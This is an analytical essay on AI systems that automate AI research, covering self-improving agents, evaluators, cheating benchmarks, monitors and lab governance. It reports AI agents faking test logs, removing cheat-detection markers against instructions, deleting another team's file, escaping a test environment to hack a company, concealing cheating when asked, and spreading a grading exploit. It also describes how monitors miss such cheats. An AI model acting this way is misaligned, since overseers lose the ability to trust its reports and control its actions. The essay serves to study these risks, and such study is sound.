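In October, Google DeepMind attributed its Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. That is in some tension with Kavukcuoglu's explanation of the four Gemini 4 releases between October 13 and November 18, which included Argon. All these causes may have contributed, and the lab may have become more confident about AI's role in the weeks between the two statements. But a safety document with measurements is better evidence than an executive's remark to a newspaper, especially one that also advertises the product.

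### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who build these systems can describe parts of the work that no company publishes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

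Seventeen participants expected roughly the same path, in which AI would first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. During the first stage, the need for human oversight would still hold research back. One professor said that in the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

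That is a prediction about human designers, not a criticism of them today. Anthropic reported something similar the following year, when engineers were producing so much code that human review had become a new bottleneck. In both cases, people become the bottleneck because automation has sped up the work around them.

In ten interviews, participants also raised compute as a constraint, describing a trade-off between using chips for a lab's own research and for serving customers. One participant thought $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab has good reason to keep its best systems for itself, and outsiders will depend even more on what companies choose to publish.

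Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that automation would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they have careers and often money invested in those systems' success, so it is hard to say which group is better placed to judge.

The sample can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. People uninterested in the idea were probably less likely to accept. Seven participants were found through publications on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so the participants' views may have changed since.

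### More hypotheses than people can test

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

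AI can speed up science even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a scientist used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test five. With AI, the scientist thinks of twenty and tests eight. The number of tests has risen by 60%, but the backlog now grows by twelve a month instead of five.

It does mean that faster tests or better selection would help this scientist more than another source of hypotheses. For the 41%, the survey is evidence against the claim that human designers limit progress by producing too few ideas. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people judge ideas too slowly, because slow judging can also cause a backlog.

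The 25% whose backlogs shrank may have gained more from AI in testing ideas than in generating them. They may also have used AI to discard poor hypotheses, or had fewer new ones. The percentages don't distinguish these explanations, and they come from people's impressions rather than counts of hypotheses.

Scientists in general are also an imperfect stand-in for AI researchers. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a computer overnight. But the pattern has appeared in AI development too. Anthropic says that working with highly capable AI has led its employees to come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company has the capacity to pursue. It gives no count, but it would gain little by inventing this problem.

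### Dated forecasts

Some experts have combined evidence of this kind to forecast when AI systems will develop their successors without people. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that this would be possible by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its article on self-improvement, but he based the forecast mainly on public information.

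Much of his evidence is about carrying out research. On one benchmark, AI agents had to train small language models to improve their scores on a set of tests. By April, the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by professional developers. On another, in which agents build machine learning systems for data science competitions, the top score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in about sixteen months.

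Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but thought it might not need to. In his view, AI advances mostly when people make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. Breakthroughs such as the transformer are rare. If he is right, machines could take over most of the work with ordinary research taste, though progress would be slower than if they also had original ideas.

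His forecast depends on how much past progress came from breakthroughs and how much from routine fixes, but he does not measure this. His doubts about originality have also become dated. The mathematical examples he had in May were modest. In one, an AI produced 13 solutions to a set of about 700 problems, and the mathematicians involved found only one of them interesting. OpenAI's results that autumn were far more original, although the problems had a clear way to check the answer.

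The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts on November 10. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the shortest forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

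Their main evidence was an estimate, apparently METR's from five days earlier, that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast therefore should not count as independent evidence that automation is close. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, METR's 80% figure and the forecasts that depend on it would need revising.

Forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. That is a good reason not to dismiss forecasts with earlier dates. But predicting a date also requires assuming how long the acceleration will continue, and one year of faster gains at one company provides little evidence about that.

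## How a machine-designed system can be checked

Once an AI system has designed a successor, somebody has to decide whether it is fit to use. That depends on whether the successor performs better than its predecessor, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether people can understand why it works.

Showing that a machine-designed system performs well does not show that it behaves as its makers intended, or that anyone knows why it performs well. For example, a lab might have a machine design a new coding agent. The old agent solved 60 of 100 programming tasks that neither agent had seen before, and the new one solves 80. Engineers read the 80 programs and confirm that they work, so the improvement is real. But the new agent has also learned to switch off the activity log its makers wanted, because logging slows it down and none of the tasks check for it. The design also differs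 from the old one in nine places, and nobody knows which changes helped.

Understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it has the right goal, but engineers who understand the system can discover a wrong goal by examining the design, before the system does any damage.

### Proving a change before making it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest approach to the performance question. It is a theoretical program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it. It works like this:

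1. A programmer writes a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's future. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The programmer adds axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true without proof. They describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment, the cost of each computation and the utility function.
3. The machine starts doing its job with an ordinary program, and also runs a proof searcher.
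4. The searcher produces possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one of them now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
5. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The statement that the searcher has to prove is:

utility of switching now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on

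The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 with no further rewrites, a rewrite would earn 110, and waiting for a better one would earn 130 on average. The machine then can't prove the statement, so it has to wait. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning it beats waiting for an alternative.

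In a talk published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that the proof for each rewrite must also cover the later rewrites it leads to, judged by the present utility function. Otherwise, a later rewrite could undo the benefit of an earlier one.

### What the proof depends on

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent and the utility function is correct. If an axiom misdescribes the hardware or the environment, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

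The utility function is harder to get right. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". Suppose engineers connect that input to a sensor that detects a clean floor. The machine might prove that it would get more reward by cleaning faster, or by tampering with the sensor, and both proofs could be correct. The Gödel machine therefore guarantees better performance on the goal as written, and it does what its makers intend only if they have written that down exactly. The guarantee also doesn't require that a person can follow the proof.

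The machine also has to ignore some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable ones. People often adopt useful changes without proof, so Schmidhuber understates what they can do when he replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". For example, nobody proved that attention heads could share keys and values without much loss; researchers found this out by training models and checking the results.

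Proofs of this kind are impractical for trained neural networks. A lab can describe a network's calculations exactly, because they are arithmetic on known weights. But to prove that a change makes a chatbot more useful, the lab would also need an exact definition of "useful" and axioms about the people who will use the chatbot and what they will ask. The weights are little help, because training produces them without any argument for why they work.

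Even small changes that sound helpful are hard to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

Some changes are much easier to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber mentions doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is almost certainly worth the short time it takes to make the change. Proof is best suited to changes like this, which affect only speed and not output, and least suited to new architectures and training objectives, because they change what a system learns.

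Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because the statement to prove is exact. OpenAI's lower limit for the Fourier transform, for instance, concerns a precisely defined set of operations, and no fact about users could make it false. A proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. This check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so people can accept a proof from a machine they don't trust. They only have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. Nobody knows how to write "this AI system is better than the last one" as a formal statement.

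### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of its 80 rounds goes roughly as follows:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
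- The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
- The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
- If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues report that the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The archive mattered because two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

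The gains also carried over to a newer underlying model and to different benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot made a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes in place of the improved agents, and progress soon tapered off. This is some evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the system never measured that ability directly. It used coding scores instead, on the assumption that an agent with a higher score would be better at rewriting itself. People had also fixed the procedure for choosing which agents to build new ones from.

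People could understand most of what changed, because the agents rewrote only ordinary code and the language model's weights stayed the same. For example, the agents added code to view a file a few lines at a time, and to try a task several times and pick the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite the code that trains the model. People would then learn much less from reading the changes, since many of the effects would be in the weights.

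The system also gamed one of the scores used to check it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that wrote fake logs showing that their code had passed tests they never ran. To discourage this, the developers created a score that used special markers to detect faked tool use, and asked the system to improve it. Some of the resulting agents did fake less. Others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of them got a perfect score because the detector couldn't detect faking without the markers.

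The developers caught this because the archive records every change to the code. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the worst offender for the best agent. Zhang and colleagues treat benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of progress, which seems right given this case.

### Letting the evaluator evolve

A fixed evaluator can limit a search, and some tasks have no good evaluator. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore have the evaluators improve along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

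One of their experiments has AI agents write scientific papers. No benchmark measures how good a new paper is, but there are records of which past papers human reviewers accepted. The system uses them in this way:

1. It divides the search into periods called epochs. Throughout an epoch, the same AI reviewer grades every paper.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
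3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it does better on that set than the current reviewer.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from a lenient reviewer and a strict one are not comparable.

A control run with a single permanent reviewer failed because the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, although people had accepted only half of the human papers in the data. Its decisions still matched people's on about 78% of human-written papers, so being fairly accurate on human work did not stop the writer from learning to write papers it would accept.

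In another run with a fixed evaluation method, the search selected a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues countered this in their own system by collecting the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarding candidate replacements for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI ones. It judged human papers with 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the reviewer that favored AI papers.

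Equal acceptance rates for AI and human papers are fair only if the papers are about equally good. Nobody knows whether they are, because no human reviewer saw the AI papers. Iacob and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 40.5% for their best AI writer, against 21.8% for the comparison system, but all four reviewers were AI systems, and one came from the same search as the writer.

The same problem affects their experiment on mathematical proofs. With three AI graders, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the lead came entirely from that grader. It was the most accurate of the three on proofs that people had graded, so its higher scores may have been correct, but it may also have come to favour the kind of proof the evolved prover writes.

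Coding is easier to check because people can run the programs. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the evolving-evaluator system solved 23 of the 28 unseen tasks (82.1%) and the fixed-evaluator version solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. The unmodified language model reached 83.0% when it did more reasoning.

### What is left of the guarantee

Schmidhuber's theorem refers to one utility function throughout. In the Red Queen version, the measure of success can change at the end of every epoch. Within an epoch the reviewer stays the same, so scores have a stable meaning and the mathematical results for searches with a fixed evaluator still apply. Those results are about finding agents that this reviewer rates highly, and they don't guarantee that one epoch's winning paper writer is better than the previous epoch's.

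The reviewers themselves come with a weaker guarantee. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within η (eta) of its true accuracy on the fixed set of human decisions, then:

true accuracy of new reviewer ≥ true accuracy of old reviewer − 2η

If the measurements are accurate to within 4 percentage points, the new reviewer could still be up to 8 points worse than the old one. The formula also covers only the papers in that set, not papers by a machine that has spent thousands of rounds learning what reviewers like. When the system also rewards reviewers for rejecting earlier AI papers, the standard for choosing a reviewer changes, so the guarantee no longer carries over from one epoch to the next.

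I would not call the changing evaluator a mistake, since the permanent one failed completely.

When evaluators are changed, the check depends more on the human decisions used to choose them. Those decisions need to be updated as machine-written work becomes less like anything in the original set.

### When the evaluator fails

The central problem in checking machine-designed systems is that the evaluator can fail. Utility functions, benchmarks and AI reviewers are all substitutes for what people want, and a search is very good at finding where they differ from it. ASI-Arch, for example, discards suspiciously large gains, but this rule catches only a kind of cheating that its makers expected.

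In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

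| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are ordinary tasks, so the rates in AI research could be higher or lower. But even 0.8% can be too high for a search that keeps only the highest-scoring designs. If a lab tests 1,000 designs and 8 outscore all the legitimate ones by cheating, those 8 will fill most of the top ten.

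Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Instructions not to cheat helped, and the strictest version reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions backfired with four models.

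Cheating can also do harm outside the test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A faulty evaluator can therefore pick the wrong design and, if a lab uses its scores for training, also teach the next model to cheat.

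Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, several leading models each attempted to cheat in about 9% to 14% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

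Test results are also less informative when a model suspects a test, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

As a partial remedy, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately plants loopholes in its tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent has used one without relying on a judge's opinion. This method reliably measures how readily a model cheats, but it can't detect a loophole that nobody knew was there.

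### Errors that pass to the next generation

A self-improving system may build its next experiment on a mistake made in the last one, whereas a person can usually correct the mistake in the next experiment. In a small example from Sakana AI, fake test logs became part of what an agent later read, and it took them as evidence that its code had passed the tests.

Small risks also add up over many generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that nobody notices, a system after 80 generations has about a 55% chance of carrying at least one. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the process could amplify the resulting misalignment from one generation to the next.

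The Red Queen system deals with part of this by erasing old scores. But it keeps the agents, so code that survived because an earlier reviewer was too lenient stays in the archive. A stricter reviewer may later give that code a low score if it can recognize the flaw.

A reviewer may be less able to check an agent's work if the two share code. In the DeepSWE experiment, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one change can improve both. But one bad change could also damage both the coder's work and the reviewer's ability to check it.

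Errors can also spread between agents that share their results. In a simulated mathematics conference with a hundred Google DeepMind agents, one agent found a flaw in the grading, and the trick for exploiting it spread through their shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. To benefit from sharing, a lab needs to check results before other agents build on them.

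A complete record of changes makes flaws easier to repair, but a person or a machine has to find them first. The lab can then trace a flaw to the agent where it first appeared, discard that agent's descendants and restart from an earlier version.

### Too much for people to read

HackBench, a test from Meta that *Aligning Autoresearch* introduced in October 2026, gives an idea of how much reading this involves.

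*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) measures how well AI monitors can find cheating in the full records of automated research. The monitor has to identify the exact commands an agent used to cheat.

*Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the typical record is more than a million characters long. It contains an average of 264 commands, and usually only one of them is a cheat. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 14 hours to read a million characters. If Discovery Loop's 5,000 improvement loops had each left a record of that length, reading them all would take 70,000 hours, far more than its staff could spare, and outside assessors would have just as much to read.

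The obvious reason to use AI reviewers is that they can read all of a machine-designed system. Human inspection can also be unreliable, as Efroni notes. And AI reviewers can improve. In one of Iacob and colleagues' comparisons, a grader from the full evolving system matched human graders' marks exactly 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a grader from a version that never replaced its evaluators, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

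The monitors still miss many cheats. The best one on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, and all but one of the other models scored below 53. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that really were cheats with the share of all cheats that the monitor flagged. If both shares were 65%, then in 1,000 records with one cheat each, the monitor would flag 1,000 commands and be right about 650 of them. People could check those 1,000 commands instead of 264,000, but 350 cheats would get through.

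Every record in HackBench contains a cheat, and people inserted 128 of the 169 cases. The scores therefore don't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in a lab where most runs contain no cheating.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 35% of cheats and their errors are independent, both will miss the same cheat about 12% of the time. Two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 35%. A lab therefore has good reason to use reviewers from a different developer than the system under review, and to prevent that system from accessing their code.

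People can then concentrate on what the AI reviewers flag, plus a random sample of what they pass. Without the random sample, nobody would know how much the reviewers miss. If one in 100 of the passed records contained a cheat, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading 300 long records would take about 4,200 hours, which is a lot of work but possible, and it works only if the readers can recognize a cheat.

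## Who may start, stop or approve machine-led design

A check on a machine-designed system matters only if somebody can act on the result, and for now that is mostly the company that built the system. The US Congress has passed no law on when a lab may hand its AI research over to AI, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide under safety policies they wrote themselves.

### Three companies, three thresholds

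Each policy names a point at which automated AI research calls for stronger precautions, but the points are far apart.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI capability in AI research. AI reaches "High" when it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can do AI research without people. One sign of this would be a superhuman research scientist. The other would be a generation's worth of improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework, dated April 2025, remains the foundation of its approach.

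Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives two alternative conditions. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example, if compute and algorithms together used to make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), which used to take two years.

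Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, separates acceleration from automation and sets a different level of security for each.

| | OpenAI ("Critical") | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, observed or expected | "Substantially" faster than in the past |
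| Replacement | A superhuman research scientist | All research scientists and engineers | Any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Consequence | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security research, full logging, alignment tests, outside review | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

A lab progressing three times as fast as before would be well past Anthropic's speed threshold but well short of OpenAI's. Google's threshold has no number, so no one can say whether the lab would have reached it.

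Only OpenAI's policy requires the company to stop, and the halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified good enough safeguards. Google requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for some uses of a model, but not for developing it further. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its closest rivals can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

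The companies are fairly open about how hard these thresholds are to apply. Anthropic reworded its threshold in April and again in July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays level because ideas are getting harder to find. In February, Anthropic (2026) had written that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Google also expects "some level of subjective analysis", and adds that the whole field must adopt its strictest security level.

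OpenAI calls the acceleration it fears "hard-to-track", and its framework does not specify safeguards for the Critical level. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company also certifies its own results. The safety document for GPT-5.5 reports tests by outside organizations for biological and cyber risks, but none for self-improvement. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed the line. This would help with the conflict of interest, but those bodies would still have to define "superhuman research scientist".

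### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model does not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

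It makes sense to count expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because it withheld them. Anthropic also does not say in the filing which models it has in mind or when it expects them.

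The date is uncertain too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line by July 15, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models at that time was low.

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and it may not have required outside review either. The policy's minimum requirement for such review applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest model does not.

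Three weeks later, Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

### Conitzer's game

Anthropic does not promise more because, in its view, a lab that stops alone may just let less careful labs take the lead. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, examines this reasoning in his paper on whether recursive self-improvement is safe.

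He argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what the process would produce. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

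Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people were picturing different outcomes. The process might stall. If it succeeded, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly through computers, one that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or one whose concepts people can't understand. In that last case, asking for human feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity is a sensible precaution for the more familiar kind of system but would hardly matter if people couldn't understand the AI. He knows of no good argument for expecting one outcome over the others, and wants clarity on this before anyone starts.

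His game has two parties, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to begin. Beginning brings a benefit of 1 to the party that does it and nothing to the other. It also causes expected damage *r* to both. If the damage from two processes adds up, one party's payoffs are:

| | The other begins | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| It begins | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| It does not | −r | 0 |

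Beginning changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does. A self-interested party therefore begins if r is below 1 and refrains if r is above 1. If r is above ½, both parties are better off when neither begins than when both do. So when r is between ½ and 1, the parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has a reason to begin even though both are worse off if they both do.

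When r = ¾, both parties get 0 if neither begins. If one begins alone, it gets ¼ and the other gets −¾. The other can then cut its loss by beginning too, which leaves both at −½. At r = ¼, both begin and each gains ½. At r = 3/2, even a completely selfish party does worse by beginning.

Damage might not add up, though. If the danger is that any such process would end humanity, two are no worse than one. When both begin, each then gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. With r = 3/2:

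- if the other party begins, joining in gives −½ and refraining gives −3/2
- if the other refrains, beginning gives −½ and refraining gives 0

Each party now wants to do whatever the other does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, although both would much prefer no candles.

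The payoffs also determine how likely a party must think its rival is to begin before it should begin too. A party that begins gets −½ for certain, while one that refrains loses 3/2 if the other begins. Beginning is therefore better if the party thinks the chance that its rival will begin is above one in three. With r = 10, that chance would have to be above 90%. The greater the danger, the surer a party must be about its rival for "they'll do it anyway" to be a good reason to begin.

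The two versions call for different remedies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs penalties because each side gains by cheating. In the candle game, neither side wants to cheat, so they mostly need a trustworthy way to see what the other is doing. Real companies fit neither version exactly. They disagree about r, and Conitzer concedes that there may be no single button to press.

### Proposals to slow or limit the process

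Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on self-improvement and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

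Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. His complaint about the size of the wait is fair. If a better model takes half a year to improve the next one, as in Burtsev's growth model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by a third to a half. Older models can also keep doing research during the wait, and a delay slows an accelerating loop without stopping it.

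OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

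The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A model that always gives the right word a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.

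Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way, and a search program constrained to stay within the limit would probably find other ways. So far the plan is only a proposal and doesn't bind any lab.

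Members of Congress have gone further. In November, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and named it a priority for the next Congress, according to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. His proposal is narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September and which has not become law. The article objects that the broader bill would cover systems that already exist. A ban on recursive self-improvement could have the same problem, because labs already use processes in which AI does some steps and people do others, and Conitzer's working group soon had to ask whether the term covers them.

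The SAFE AI Act would regulate machine-led design instead of banning it. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

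### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors started work before any law was in place. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

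OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redaction can hide a great deal, as it did in METR's study of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. But in its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it, so that readers could at least tell if something important was missing.

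The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can warn the public, but neither company's announcement gives an assessor the power to stop a training run. A law like the one Amodei proposes, which would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, would add that power.

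### Never, on conditions, or without delay

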